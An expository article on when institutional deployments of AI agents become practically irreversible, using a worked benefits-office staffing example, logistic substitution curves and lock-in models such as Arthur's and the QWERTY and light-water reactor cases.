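# When the deployment of AI agents in institutions becomes practically irreversible

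## What does it mean for an AI deployment to be practically irreversible?

A deployment of artificial intelligence (AI) is practically irreversible when the institution running it wants to remove it and in principle could, but removal would be a greater burden than the institution can or will bear. Economists and ecologists developed most of the vocabulary for this while studying other subjects, such as typewriter keyboards and the loss of species. Firms, public agencies, hospitals and armed forces are now building AI agents into their daily work. All of these are institutions in the sense used here, which means organisations that have a continuing duty to deliver something and cannot simply close while they reorganise. Safety rules for such organisations often assume that a system that turns out badly can be removed, so it matters a good deal when, if ever, that stops being true.

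### Agents, and how far they reach into an institution

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a goal and carries out several steps towards it with tools, such as a database or a payment system, without a person directing each step. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* defines an agent similarly, but reserves "agentic AI" for systems made of several coordinated agents. To qualify for *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a product had to make at least three tool calls on its own from a high-level instruction, and be able to change things on a computer as well as read them. It also had to be general, which excluded products built for a single trade. An agent that only handles benefit claims would not qualify, though it is the sort of system an office rebuilds its work around.

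Adoption share is the fraction of institutions, or of tasks, in which a technology is used. It is the measure surveys report most often, but estimates vary widely. The Federal Reserve (2026) compared US estimates from late 2025 and found a range from 18% to 78%. The 18% figure counts every firm equally, while the 78% figure comes from a different survey and weights firms by number of employees. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, reports that weighting by employment raises the 18% only to 32%, so most of the remaining gap must come from differences between the surveys.

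Integration depth is a separate measure of how much of a workflow the institution has rebuilt around the technology. Most firms in the Census data have not integrated AI deeply. Of those using AI, 57% use it in three or fewer business functions, 66% use it only to assist with tasks, and just 2% report that it reduced employment. These figures cover AI of every kind, and agents may well lead institutions to integrate more deeply. Bryan (2025), in *Agentic AI as a Social Phenomenon*, points out that a worker can try a chatbot alone, whereas an organisation gets the most from an agent only by changing who reports to whom, what skills it employs and which contracts it signs. In the Census data, using AI across more functions is associated with falls in employment, while workers' use of AI in their own tasks has no significant association after controlling for that breadth and for operational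 investment. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that depth is a better indicator than use of whether anybody remains who could take the work back.

Those people are part of the fallback, meaning the staff, skills, records and older systems that could resume the work. Writing about British financial firms in *The AI Resilience Gap*, Shelby (2026) sets a strict standard, that a fallback that is "documented but not resourced is not a control". To meet it, a firm needs staff for the manual route who practise it and remain competent without the AI.

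Reversal cost is the money, time and output that an institution gives up to return work to people or to older software. It comes in degrees. *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making* (Verbruggen, 2013) describes a scale from flexibility through rigidity to preclusion, and treats the cost of revoking a decision as changing over time. A deployment that an office could easily undo in its first month may be very hard to undo in its fifth year, even if the office has made no new decision about it since.

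### Vendor replacement, rollback and narrowing

People use "reversal" for three actions. Vendor replacement exchanges one supplier's AI for another's, so AI still does the work. Rollback returns the work to people or to older software. Narrowing keeps the AI but reduces what it may do, for instance by requiring a clerk to approve the decisions an agent drafts.

An institution may be able to switch AI suppliers easily but be unable to return to manual work. Shelby calls a dependency "substitutable" if another model or provider could step in, "degradable" if the service could fall back on a manual process or a fixed set of rules, and "irreducible" if neither is possible. A bank with three interchangeable suppliers and no staff left who can do the work manually is well protected if one supplier goes bankrupt, but has no protection against a fault that all three share. Shared faults are plausible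 because nearly all of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues examined run on three families of models (GPT, Claude and Gemini). Switching suppliers may not change the underlying model.

The authority to stop using an AI system is also different from the ability to do so. In *Who Can Change Course?*, Tran (2026) imagines a hospital that has full control on paper, because its oversight committee can order an AI system's suspension, but has no safe way to deliver the service without it. Tran also argues that whether an alternative is feasible depends on the particular decision, the level of service people will accept, the resources available and the time allowed. A right to terminate the contract is weak evidence that an institution can stop using a system. A tested migration or a funded continuity plan is better evidence.

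### Unable, unable to afford it, or unwilling

People who say "we can't go back" may mean that going back is physically impossible, that it costs too much, or that nobody wants to. Physical impossibility is rare in office work. It means that no amount of money could restore the old process, perhaps because the only records of how it worked are gone. Unwillingness is common, and people often mistake it for irreversibility.

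*The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026), a mathematical model of how organisations divide tasks between people and machines, shows how a preference for the cheaper option can be mistaken for irreversibility. One of its results is called "irreversibility of automation". Once an AI agent costs less than a human worker, after an allowance for risk, the cheapest division of labour never returns the task to that worker. The result assumes that human costs stay fixed and that switching costs are negligible. But if switching costs are negligible, the organisation can return the task to the worker at any time, and it keeps the AI only because the AI is cheaper. The paper lists changes that would bring the worker back, including a riskier AI or a new regulation. Those are the circumstances in which an organisation would want a rollback, and in the model the rollback then happens with negligible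 switching costs.

Liebowitz and Margolis's *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* makes a related distinction among three kinds of persistence. In the first, an early choice binds later ones but does no harm. In the second, the choice turns out to be regrettable and costly to change, though nobody could have known this at the time. In the third, people knew of a better and feasible option but did not take it. The two economists thought this last kind rare. Their argument implies that an institution makes no mistake by staying with a bad system when leaving would cost more than it gains. Any mistake came earlier, and was avoidable only if someone could have seen the cost of leaving building up.

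Long use is weak evidence that a deployment is practically irreversible, because the institution may be content with its agents. Showing practical irreversibility requires a case where an institution had a reason to stop using them and found it too hard to do so. Contentment also makes stopping harder, since an office that is happy with its agents has no reason to keep the clerks it would need if it changed its mind.

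### One benefits office, with 60 clerks or with 10

In a hypothetical benefits office, 100 clerks used to decide 10,000 claims a month, or 100 each. AI agents now decide all of them. In one version, the office has kept 60 trained clerks, who recheck samples of the agents' decisions by hand; in the other, it has kept 10. Then someone discovers a serious fault, and the agents must stop at once.

Assume the following:

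- New claims keep arriving at 10,000 a month, and the office takes the oldest first.
- The remaining clerks can return to deciding claims immediately, at their old speed.
- Recruits arrive after three months. They train for six, decide nothing in that time, and then work at full speed.
- One trained clerk, teaching full time, can take four recruits. Later classes start without a gap.
- Nobody leaves. The office builds up to 120 clerks, because 100 would only hold the backlog level, and shrinks to 100 once the backlog is gone.

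With 60 clerks, the office falls behind by 4,000 claims a month for three months. It then hires 60 recruits and assigns 15 clerks to teach them. That leaves 45 clerks on claims, and the shortfall rises to 5,500 a month for six months. The backlog peaks at 45,000 claims. From then on, 120 clerks decide 12,000 claims a month and reduce the backlog by 2,000 a month.

With 10 clerks, the office at first falls behind by 9,000 claims a month. It needs 110 recruits, but its 10 clerks can teach only 40 at a time. Teaching them takes six months, during which the clerks do nothing else and the office processes no claims. The office then has 50 clerks, and 18 of them must spend another six months teaching the other 70 recruits before it has the 120 it needs.

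| | 60 clerks kept | 10 clerks kept |
|---|---|---|
| Share of claims decided by agents before the stop | 100% | 100% |
| Months until the office keeps up with new claims | 9 | 15 |
| Largest backlog | 45,000 | 127,800 |
| Longest wait for a decision | 4.5 months | 12.8 months |
| Months until the backlog is gone | 32 | 79 |

The adoption share is the same in both versions. In a survey, either would count as one institution that uses AI, with agents handling every claim.

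The example's assumptions are optimistic. The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Staffing, Productivity, and Processing Times at State Disability Determination Services* (2025) gives real figures for the state offices that decide disability claims for the US Social Security Administration (SSA). New examiners train for about a year, often under experienced staff who stop or reduce their own casework, and an office sees the benefit after about two years. In New Jersey, hiring alone takes nine months. Disability claims are harder than many others, but if recruits take nine months to arrive and twelve to train, the longest wait in the example grows to about 10 months with 60 clerks and 28 months with 10. Departures would lengthen the wait further. The state offices lost an average of 19% of their examiners a year between 2019 and 2023. At that rate, an office of 120 must hire about 23 people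 a year to stay the same size.

Having enough staff also doesn't guarantee that an institution could do the work without AI agents. The Social Security Advisory Board (2025) reports that the state offices had about as many examiners in 2021 as in 2018, yet made 20% fewer decisions. The SSA's actuaries attribute this to a 21% fall in the number of fully trained examiners who were free to work on cases, since others were teaching. The pandemic also made medical records harder to get, which probably explains some of the drop.

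The delay in the example is more alarming than the extra payroll. Over the 79 months that the 10-clerk version needs, it uses only 378 more paid clerk-months than the 60-clerk version. Running with 50 fewer clerks saves that much in under eight months. On payroll alone, letting the clerks go looks sensible even to a manager who expects a rollback one day, because most of the burden of reversal falls on claimants waiting for a decision.

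It also matters how suddenly the agents stop. If they could keep working until the recruits were ready, the office with 10 clerks would need 15 months and a training budget, and no backlog would form. The same office could therefore stop using agents gradually but not in an emergency. Narrowing the agents' role to drafting decisions for clerks to approve would not solve this either. If checking a draft takes a fifth as long as deciding a claim from scratch, approving 10,000 drafts a month would take 20 clerks, twice as many as the office has.

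### Where a threshold could lie

Now suppose that the law lets no claimant wait more than six months. Under the first set of assumptions, an office needs to have kept at least 46 clerks to roll back within the law. That number is a threshold, a level below which rollback becomes practically impossible. The longest wait rises smoothly as the number of clerks falls, and with 45 clerks it is about three days over the legal limit. With the slower hiring and training, the threshold moves from 46 clerks to 78.

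The threshold for irreversibility also depends on who would have to reverse the deployment. Pols and Romijn (2013), in *Irreversible Social Change*, argue that a change is irreversible only for a particular party, given that party's capacities and resources. A national government might lend clerks to an office that could not recover alone, but outside help has limits. Even at a high in 2025, the federal units that assist state disability offices were processing only 4.8% of claims.

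Other writers also see the danger in lost human capacity. Shu and Wei (2026), in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, describe how, once a system is central to a workflow, staffing falls, procedures for exceptions decay, and a provisional choice becomes steadily harder to reverse. Their account is theoretical, and the difficulty rises gradually, with no threshold, as in the benefits office. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) proposes a "reversibility threshold", past which institutions can no longer rebuild lost expertise by normal means. The paper is speculative. It gives no value for the threshold and predicts that it will shift with the speed of AI progress and the depth of delegation.

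Adoption share is still an appealing measure because surveys already track it and it often follows a predictable S-shaped, or logistic, curve. Some economic models of lock-in, where users stay because leaving is costly, have thresholds where behavior changes abruptly, and some show hysteresis, in which undoing a change takes a bigger push than making it did. A regulator who must choose between acting early on thin evidence and acting late on an entrenched technology would want to know which of these patterns AI agents follow, and whether some measurable quantity has a level beyond which an institution that wants to remove its agents can no longer practically do so. The regulator would also need to know whether that quantity is adoption share, integration depth, or how much of the fallback remains, and whether anyone could find the level before an institution tries to remove its agents and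 fails.

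## What do logistic substitution curves say about going back?

Forecasters have fitted S-shaped curves to the spread of new technologies since the 1950s, often with great success. The curves describe how fast a new method displaces an old one. They contain almost no information about whether the old method could return, because their equation is based on the assumption that it will not. A regulator who plots the adoption of AI agents will therefore not find a point of no return on the curve, whether or not one exists.

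### The Fisher-Pry model

The standard version of the curve comes from Fisher and Pry, two researchers at General Electric. In *A simple substitution model of technological change* (1971), they treated many technical advances as competition between two ways of meeting the same need, such as margarine and butter. Dattée, FitzPatrick and Weil note in *The dynamics of technological substitutions* that the model also assumes that new technologies often displace old ones completely, and that the fractional rate at which the new replaces the old is proportional to how much of the old is left. Fisher and Pry also claimed that once a substitution has gained a few percent of the market, it will go on to completion. Marchetti and Nakicenovic call this the model's basic assumption in *The Dynamics of Energy Systems and the Logistic Substitution Model* (1979).

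Let f be the new technology's share of the market at time t, and let k be a constant. The assumption about the rate then becomes

df/dt = k f (1 − f)

and its solution is the logistic curve

f = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(t − t₀)))

where t₀ is the date at which the share passes one half. The same equation can take the form

ln(f / (1 − f)) = k(t − t₀)

The ratio f/(1 − f) is the new technology's share divided by the old one's. Plotted against time on a logarithmic scale, it forms a straight line with slope k, so a forecaster can extend the line through the early data to predict later shares. Fisher and Pry defined the takeover time as the time the new technology needs to go from a 10% share to 90%. The ratio rises 81-fold in that time, from 1/9 to 9, so the takeover time is ln(81)/k, or about 4.4/k.

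Fisher and Pry tested the model on 17 substitutions, which Peterka (1977) lists in *Macrodynamics of Technological Change*. The takeover time was 58 years for synthetic over natural rubber, 42 years for open-hearth steelmaking over the Bessemer process, and 10.5 years for the basic oxygen furnace over the open hearth. When Fisher and Pry rescaled time to allow for these differences, all 17 cases fell close to a single curve. The main outliers came from rubber during the Second World War, when a large effort to promote synthetic rubber pushed it off the curve.

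### The same two surveys, with and without a ceiling

Suppose one survey finds AI agents doing 2% of some kind of task, and another finds them doing 8% three years later. The ratio f/(1 − f) has grown by a factor of 4.26, so k is ln(4.26)/3, or about 0.48 per year. At that rate, agents will do half of the tasks about five years after the second survey, and the takeover time is about nine years.

This calculation assumes that agents will eventually do all of the tasks, but some may be too risky to hand over or too rare to be worth automating. To allow for a ceiling L, the forecaster replaces f/(1 − f) with f/(L − f) and fits the line again. With a ceiling of 40%, the share never reaches 50%, k is slightly higher, at 0.52, and the takeover time (now from 4% to 36%) is about eight and a half years.

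| Years after the second survey | Share if the ceiling is 100% | Share if the ceiling is 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0% | 8.0% |
| 1 | 12.4% | 11.8% |
| 2 | 18.6% | 16.6% |
| 3 | 27.0% | 21.7% |
| 5 | 49.3% | 30.8% |
| 10 | 91.6% | 39.1% |

Both curves pass exactly through both survey results, as would a curve with any other ceiling above 8%. A year later they are only half a percentage point apart, which no existing survey could detect because estimates of AI use differ from one another by far more. Mercure (2013), in *An age structured demographic theory of technological change*, points out that fitting a logistic curve takes data from beyond its inflexion point, which is halfway to the ceiling. He concludes that forecasters can measure the timescale reliably only for transitions that have already happened. Modis (2024), in *Forecasting Energy Needs with Logistics*, fitted a logistic to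 monthly figures for US oil from fracking and judged the fit excellent, but the ceiling was still uncertain by 30% in either direction when production was 30% of the way along the curve.

Early data can also overstate the speed of substitution. Marchetti and Nakicenovic warn that a new energy source often grows very fast at first on outside money, which they call an "investment in faith", then slows at around 2% or 3% of the market, when it has to pay its own way. Natural gas kept up its early pace until it had as much as 10%. If AI agents behave similarly, a slope measured between 2% and 8% may reflect the subsidised phase, in which case both columns of the table would be too high.

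### Why the curve has no threshold

In the equation df/dt = k f (1 − f), the share f grows whenever k is positive and f is between zero and one. A technology with 0.1% of the market therefore grows towards 100% as surely as one with 60%, only later. If the model includes a ceiling, the share grows towards that instead. There is no level in between at which retreat becomes harder than it was before. The model in effect rules out reversal from the first adopter onwards, and a good fit to past data does not establish that assumption. For a curve to have a threshold, the share would have to shrink below some level and grow above it, as in some of the models economists have built to study lock-in.

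Fisher and Pry's "few percent" is a rule of thumb for when a substitution is established enough to forecast. It does not appear in their equation, and it is not a threshold of this kind either. Whether the rule holds depends on how many technologies reach a few percent and then fail.

The 10%, 50% and 90% marks on the curve are conventions. The share grows fastest at 50%, in percentage points per year, but reaching that mark changes nothing for an institution that wants to leave. The 10% and 90% marks are arbitrary. If Fisher and Pry had measured takeover from 5% to 95%, the first curve in the example would have a takeover time of about 12 years instead of nine, even though the curve itself would be the same.

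The curve also leaves out the staff an institution could fall back on, so the benefits office with 60 clerks and the one with 10 would be at the same point on it.

### Running the curve backwards

The model allows a reversal if k can change sign. *Killer Technologies* (2019) quotes Fisher and Pry as writing that the speed of a substitution measures an "unbalance" between the two rivals and is not a simple measure of technical advance. If the balance tips the other way, the new technology's share should fall.

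Peterka derived k from the costs of the two technologies. He assumed that producers of an established technology pay for expansion out of the margin between price and cost. If both technologies need the same investment to add a unit of capacity, then k equals the old technology's unit cost minus the new one's, divided by that investment. If the new technology costs more per unit, k is negative and the new technology dies out, even if it already has part of the market. Peterka's example is the airship, which lost to the aeroplane.

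Suppose that agents have taken over most of the work in the earlier example, and that a fault or a new regulation then makes them the more expensive option, so that k becomes −0.48. Agents' share of the work then falls from 90% to 50% in 4.5 years. The fall to 50% takes 9.5 years from 99%, and about 14 years from 99.9%. The return is slower when less of the old method survives, because the old method can regrow only from what is left of it, just as only the benefits office's remaining clerks could train new ones. The return remains possible at any share below 100%. At 100%, nothing is left to regrow, and Peterka observes that no technology can start from zero without outside help.

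In this version, going back follows the same curve in reverse, so there is no hysteresis. *On the changeover timescales of technology transitions and induced efficiency changes* (2012) derives a more general equation in which the two directions can differ in speed. The speed of adoption depends on how quickly suppliers can build the new technology and how long the old equipment lasts. The speed of return depends on how quickly the old technology can be rebuilt and how long the new equipment lasts. For an office that can install an agent in weeks but needs a year or more to train an examiner, this would make going back much slower than going forward, but not impossible. The direction of change depends on what investors prefer, so the paper cautions against reading much into a rate fitted to past data without knowing those preferences.

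The same S-shaped curve can also arise when going back is even easier. In Narayanan and Pace (2025), *Can the Nexus of Scaling Laws Coupled with Constant or Variable Elasticity*, a new product's share follows a logistic curve exactly if its price relative to the old product falls by a constant percentage each year and buyers respond to relative prices with a constant elasticity. The share depends only on current relative prices, not on past purchases, so buyers in this model cannot be locked in. With an elasticity of 2, doubling the new product's price would cut its share from 80% to 50% at once, and returning the price to its earlier level would restore the share.

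An older explanation of the logistic curve, which *The dynamics of innovation diffusion* (2026) traces to work on population growth in 1838, is contagion, in which people who have adopted influence people who have not. So imitation, reinvested margins and falling prices can all produce the same curve, but they have different implications for going back. Adopters who follow their neighbours may leave when the neighbours do, buyers who follow prices leave when prices change, and producers who have scrapped the old plant may need outside money to restart it. It is impossible to tell from the rising curve alone which of these applies.

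### Coal and nuclear power after 1979

Marchetti and Nakicenovic, at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), carried out the most ambitious test of logistic substitution. They treated wood, coal, oil, gas and nuclear power as technologies competing for one market. Because the Fisher-Pry model handles only two technologies, they divided each source's life into growth, saturation and decline. Growing and declining sources follow logistic curves, and the oldest source that is still growing takes whatever share the others leave. Once a source begins to decline, it loses share steadily, and newcomers have no effect on it. Like the Fisher-Pry model, theirs therefore rules out a comeback by assumption.

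Curves fitted only to data from 1900 to 1920 tracked the world's energy mix for the next fifty years, through a depression and a war. At the end of that period, the error for natural gas was about seven percentage points. They wrote that it was as though the system had "a schedule, a will, and a clock". They then extended the curves into the future, describing the attempt as exploratory.

*Forecasting the Mix of World Energy Needs by mid-21st Century* (Modis, 2024) gives figures for comparison. Its values for 2022 come from curves fitted to data up to 2020.

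| Source | Forecast in 1979 | Share of world energy in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | A relatively rapid phase-out | About 27% |
| Nuclear | 6% in 2000 (10% in a faster scenario), and still growing | 4% |
| Natural gas | The dominant source over the next 50 years | 25%, behind oil at 30% |
| Solar | Negligible for 50 years | About 2% |

The cautious forecast for nuclear power was close to the actual share in 2000 but wrong about the direction after that. A logistic line from nuclear's 2% share in 1977 through 6% in 2000 reaches about 16% by 2022, whereas the actual share peaked and then fell. Marchetti and Nakicenovic had called nuclear the weakest point of their predictions, since its share was still too small to show a slope. But its later history contradicts the model's basic assumption, because nuclear power gained more than a few percent of the market and then lost ground. Coal departed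 from the model in the opposite way, persisting when it was supposed to be in irreversible decline. For West Germany, the same curves had oil virtually disappearing by 2000, when it was still the country's largest source of energy.

These departures had begun before the report appeared. Modis, who still defends logistic forecasting, dates the first to the mid-1960s and calls the classic picture "unquestionably no longer valid". He says that proponents long dismissed the departures as temporary, and that IIASA was still publishing the unchanged model in 2002.

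*The Automobile Road to Technological Change* (Nakicenovic, 1986) shows that energy sources in the United States had sometimes strayed from their logistic curves for more than two decades and then returned, as coal and oil did in the 1940s and 1950s. Nakicenovic thought coal and gas might return from their latest departures too. This was a fair inference from the American record, but it makes the model very hard to refute. An institution deciding whether it can still withdraw an AI system cannot wait twenty years to learn whether a dip in adoption was temporary.

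Modis responds by regrouping the data. He combines coal and oil, adds renewables as a separate competitor and starts in 1965, which gives roughly straight lines again. He also notes that Fisher and Pry warned of substitutions that stop short because some segments of a market are "locked". Both points have merit, and grouping coal with oil as heavy polluters is not arbitrary, but he chose the combinations because they yield straight lines, so the good fit is weak evidence. The forecasts are also unstable. With data up to 2017, Modis projected that renewables other than hydropower would supply 5.4% of the world's energy in 2050. With three more years of data, restated in different units and grouped differently, the projection became 28%.

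People at IIASA knew that the method lacked a theoretical basis. Wolf Häfele, who led the institute's energy programme, conceded in the preface to Spinrad's *Market Substitution Models and Economic Parameters* (1980) that without one, nobody had been able to argue rigorously that future substitutions would follow the same rules as past ones. Peterka had proposed a basis, but Häfele considered it suited to centrally planned economies. Spinrad tried to develop one for market economies, but both of his versions implied that an industry with no growth would never change its technology, which he found implausible. Their colleague Fleck derived the curves from many small, unrelated decisions. Marchetti, Nakicenovic and colleagues (1978), in their executive summary of *The Dynamics of Energy Systems and the Logistic Substitution Model*, identify the weak point of his theory, which is that its critical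 parameters can be measured only after the event. Peterka called the existing models "fatalistic" because in them the past determines the future, and he doubted that anyone could accept this in general.

### Old technologies that rally or collapse

Even substitutions that go to completion can depart from the logistic curve along the way. Dattée and his co-authors write that when steamships began to threaten sail, shipbuilders responded in 1845 with the clipper, an extremely fast sailing ship, and the advance of steam stalled for about 30 years. It resumed around 1875 with better engines and cheaper steel. Nakicenovic uses the American merchant fleet as an example of regular substitution, and the long trend does dominate a chart of nearly two centuries, but the stall would have lasted most of a shipowner's working life.

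Computer memory shows the opposite pattern. Dattée and colleagues found that in nine of ten changeovers between chip generations from 1978 to 2005, sales of the old generation fell abruptly at about the time the new one began to offer more memory per dollar. Buyers who had not yet committed themselves stopped considering the old chip. A standard diffusion curve fitted to earlier sales would not have predicted the fall. Dattée (2017), in *Convex drops in technological substitutions*, reports that this happens in many substitutions.

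A sudden collapse is the more worrying departure from the logistic curve for anyone who hopes to go back. An institution might plan to keep an older software system as a fallback, assuming from a smooth curve that its supplier will have customers for another decade. If the other customers leave all at once, the supplier may stop maintaining the system long before then, even if the institution's own adoption share has not changed.

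### Which substitutions enter the record

The claim that a few percent leads to completion means that nearly all technologies that reach a few percent go on to win. Testing it requires a list that includes technologies that reached 5% and then retreated. Fisher and Pry's 17 cases are mostly replacements that were well advanced or finished when they wrote. Margarine, detergents and synthetic fibres had already shown that they could compete. The excellent fit shows that successful substitutions tend to follow a logistic path, but it doesn't show how often substitutions succeed.

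Marchetti and Nakicenovic examined a broader collection of about 300 cases and found a consistently high goodness of fit. They say they chose which cases to print mainly for teaching purposes, and there is no reason to doubt this. But the 300 cases came from 60 sets of energy data, and many overlap, so they amount to far fewer than 300 independent tests. The same rise of oil, for example, appears in the figures for the world, for groups of countries and for single countries. The collection also covers only sources that had become large enough to appear in energy statistics, which excludes many failures.

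The need for data adds to the problem. If a forecaster can measure k reliably only after a transition has passed its midpoint, as Mercure argues, then the technologies with well-measured curves are nearly all winners. Tracking the market shares of only two competitors can hide technologies that didn't win. Mercure cites a criticism that Nakicenovic's chart of cars replacing horses leaves out electric trams and bicycles. Both influenced the development of the car, but neither took over the market.

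Another reason histories of this sort contain few examples of rollback is that wood, coal and sail each lost their position to a newer technology, and nobody was trying to return to an older one. A falling share therefore shows that an established technology can be replaced, but not that people can do without it. If an institution replaced its AI agents with a better successor, the agents' share would fall in the same way, but the institution would still not have its clerks back.

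One entry on Fisher and Pry's list, the replacement of metal by plastic in cars, tested their rule before the outcome was known. They gave it a takeover time of 16 years and a midpoint in 1981, ten years after their article appeared. On that curve, plastic already had about 6% of the market in 1971 and should have had 90% by 1989, but cars are still made mostly of metal.

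## Where do lock-in models place the point of no return?

The logistic curve has no point of no return because k, a technology's advantage over its rival, is constant. In lock-in models, the advantage grows with the number of users, which is enough to create a threshold. Depending on the model, the threshold is a lead counted in users, a market share or a level of AI capability. None of the models gives a figure that a regulator could apply to AI agents. The best-known model also concerns a choice between two new technologies, so it describes vendor replacement better than rollback.

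### Arthur's two technologies and two kinds of user

The economist W. Brian Arthur published the standard model of lock-in in a 1989 article. Page reports in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In* that the article has over 13,000 citations. Arthur's 1983 working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, already contains the full model. It begins with an island where many people get cars at about the same time and no rule says which side of the road to use. Drivers choose at random at first, but once one side is well ahead, everyone uses it, and paying a few drivers to change sides would achieve nothing.

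In the formal version, technologies A and B compete to replace an outdated one. Users arrive one at a time, when their old equipment wears out. Each takes whichever technology offers more at that moment and keeps it for good. Half of the users (type R) naturally prefer A, the other half (type S) prefer B, and they arrive in random order. Both technologies become more attractive as more people choose them. This can happen because experience improves the design, or because users need to connect with one another. The encyclopedia article *Path Dependence* gives the example of a railway gauge, which is worth more to a railway if its neighbours use it too.

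| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| Type R | a_R + r n_A | b_R + r n_B |
| Type S | a_S + s n_A | b_S + s n_B |

Here n_A and n_B are the numbers of people who have already chosen each technology, and r and s are the extra payoffs per existing user. A type-S user gives up B for A once

n_A − n_B > (b_S − a_S)/s

and a type-R user gives up A for B once

n_B − n_A > (a_R − b_R)/r.

Once either of these happens, both types choose the same technology, and every new arrival adds to its lead. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, a short restatement of the 1989 version, calls this barrier "a point of no return".

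Suppose that with no other users, type R gets a payoff of 10 from A and 8 from B, while type S gets 8 from A and 11 from B. Each existing user of an option adds 0.1 to its payoff. Type S then switches to A when A leads by more than 30 users, and type R switches to B when B leads by more than 20. Until then, each new user is equally likely to move the lead one step toward A or toward B. B wins about 60% of the time because it needs a smaller lead, and the market locks in after an average of roughly 600 people have chosen.

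If A locks in at about that point, with a lead of 31 among 601 users, its market share is only 52.6%. After a lucky early run, it could lock in with the same lead among only 101 users, a share of 65%. Because lock-in depends on the lead in number of users, it can happen at different market shares, and a survey that finds a 53–47 split can't show whether the contest is still open.

The size of the lead also determines how large a subsidy must be to change a user's choice. When A is 31 users ahead, a type-S user gains 0.1 by choosing it over B, so a small payment would switch the choice to B. When A is 231 ahead, the gain is 20.1. Arthur concludes that small subsidies will not revive a technology that has fallen behind, while large ones may drive out the leader. A government with a clear favourite does best to support it at the outset.

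Arthur's model leaves out the old technology, which is its main limitation for an institution that wants to remove its AI agents. Users choose between A and B, and nobody ever switches back. If A and B are two suppliers of agents, the model shows how one could become impossible to replace, but not whether an office could return to clerks. The barrier also depends on returns that keep rising. Arthur notes that both technologies can survive if returns level off, and that the sharp barrier becomes gradual if users differ in more than two ways.

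### A threshold in the adoption share

A model of rollback has to keep the old method available. The simplest way to do this is to take the logistic equation and replace the constant k with an advantage that depends on the adoption share f:

df/dt = f (1 − f)(a + r f)

Here a is the technology's advantage when nobody else uses it, and r is now the extra advantage it has when everyone does. Both are rates per year, like k. For AI agents, r might be positive because suppliers stop maintaining older software as customers leave it, or because colleges stop training people for work that few employers still do by hand.

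Let r = 0.5 and a = −0.3. The only institution using agents would be at a disadvantage of 0.3. If every other institution used them too, it would have an advantage of 0.2 over one that did not. The advantage is zero when 60% of institutions use agents (f = 0.6). The share grows until everyone uses agents if it starts above that level, and shrinks towards zero if it starts below.

Full adoption is therefore stable, and an institution that withdraws on its own will be drawn back. But if 45% of institutions withdraw together, the share using agents falls to 55%, agents become a disadvantage for those that still use them, and the rest slowly withdraw too. The share takes 21 years to fall from 55% to 10%, and even from 40% it takes ten years. At 59%, it drops by only about a tenth of a percentage point in the first year, and at 61% it rises by about as much, so two sectors on opposite sides of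 the threshold could look the same for years.

Without coordination, institutions stop using agents only if agents are a disadvantage even when everyone uses them. That requires a + r to be negative, so a must fall below −0.5.

When almost nobody uses agents, adoption takes off only if a is above zero, but once everyone uses them, it reverses only if a is below −0.5. Between these values, the outcome depends on history, an effect called hysteresis. Suppose agents arrive with a = 0.05 and spread to nearly every institution, and then someone finds a serious fault that reduces a to −0.3. Institutions keep the agents because a is still above −0.5, even though they would never have adopted them in large numbers if they had known about the fault from the start.

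| Advantage when nobody else uses it (a) | Threshold share | Share that must leave together, starting from full adoption |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 20% | More than 80% |
| −0.2 | 40% | More than 60% |
| −0.3 | 60% | More than 40% |
| −0.4 | 80% | More than 20% |
| −0.5 | 100% | Any departure is enough |

The threshold depends on how good the agents turn out to be, and worse agents are easier to abandon. To know the dangerous share in advance, a regulator would have to predict how bad a still-undiscovered fault will be, and would also have to know r. If r were 0.2 instead of 0.5, agents with a = −0.3 would be a disadvantage at every share, so there would be no lock-in.

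A threshold also isn't evidence that anything has gone wrong. The telephone has a negative a and a large r, because it is useless to a sole owner and valuable when everyone has one, but few people would call its spread a bad outcome.

The equation also leaves out each institution's own reversal cost, which can produce hysteresis even when r is zero. A benefits office may adopt agents as soon as they save money, but return to clerks only when the harm the agents do exceeds the cost of hiring and training new staff. A coordinated withdrawal would not help that office, and might hurt it if every office tried to recruit at once.

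### The QWERTY keyboard

Economists have argued about lock-in mainly through a few historical cases, and the typewriter keyboard is the most famous. According to Arthur, Christopher Sholes arranged the keys in 1873 so that the typing bars would jam less often. Remington built about 1,000 machines with this layout, employers bought them, typists learned on them, and other manufacturers copied the arrangement. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, used lock-in to explain why August Dvorak's later design was rejected, as were seven earlier improvements patented between 1909 and 1924.

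Arthur repeated a report that Dvorak's keyboard was 35% faster than QWERTY. In *The Fable of the Keys*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) replied that there is virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior. The ergonomic studies they cite put Dvorak's advantage at 2.3%, 5% and 6.2%. With a gain that small, an experienced typist might reasonably decide not to retrain. In their later classification of persistence, QWERTY's survival would then be harmless, or at worst a regrettable result that nobody could have foreseen.

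David answered that the two had mischaracterised the history. Other defenders of his account point out that nobody has offered a credible alternative explanation of how the layout came to prevail. This is a fair point about its origins, since early sales and typing schools probably did matter more than speed. But it is weak support for a point of no return, which requires people who wanted to switch and could not. Anyone can now change the layout of a computer keyboard in its settings and retrain without waiting for others, but few people do, apparently because the gain is too small to be worth the effort.

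Laboratory evidence also favours the sceptics. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) describes experiments by Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan, who looked for markets that stayed with an inferior product and found none. They concluded that this kind of lock-in is more a worry for theorists than a problem in real markets. That conclusion goes too far for institutions, because people in a laboratory market haven't dismissed the staff who knew the old method. Switching is probably much easier for them than for an office that has.

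### Light-water reactors

Nuclear power is a better example of lock-in, because reactors are expensive and take years to build, and engineers learn a lot from each one. In *Nuclear Power Reactors*, Cowan (1990) examined why most nuclear power stations use light-water reactors, which are cooled by ordinary water, although many experts considered other designs better. He concluded that light-water reactors became dominant because they were adopted early and developed heavily. The US Navy had developed them for submarines, which gave them a head start when electricity companies began to order reactors.

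According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water*, gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate in the first years of civilian nuclear power. Pressurised-water reactors, the main light-water type, still lead among plants under construction.

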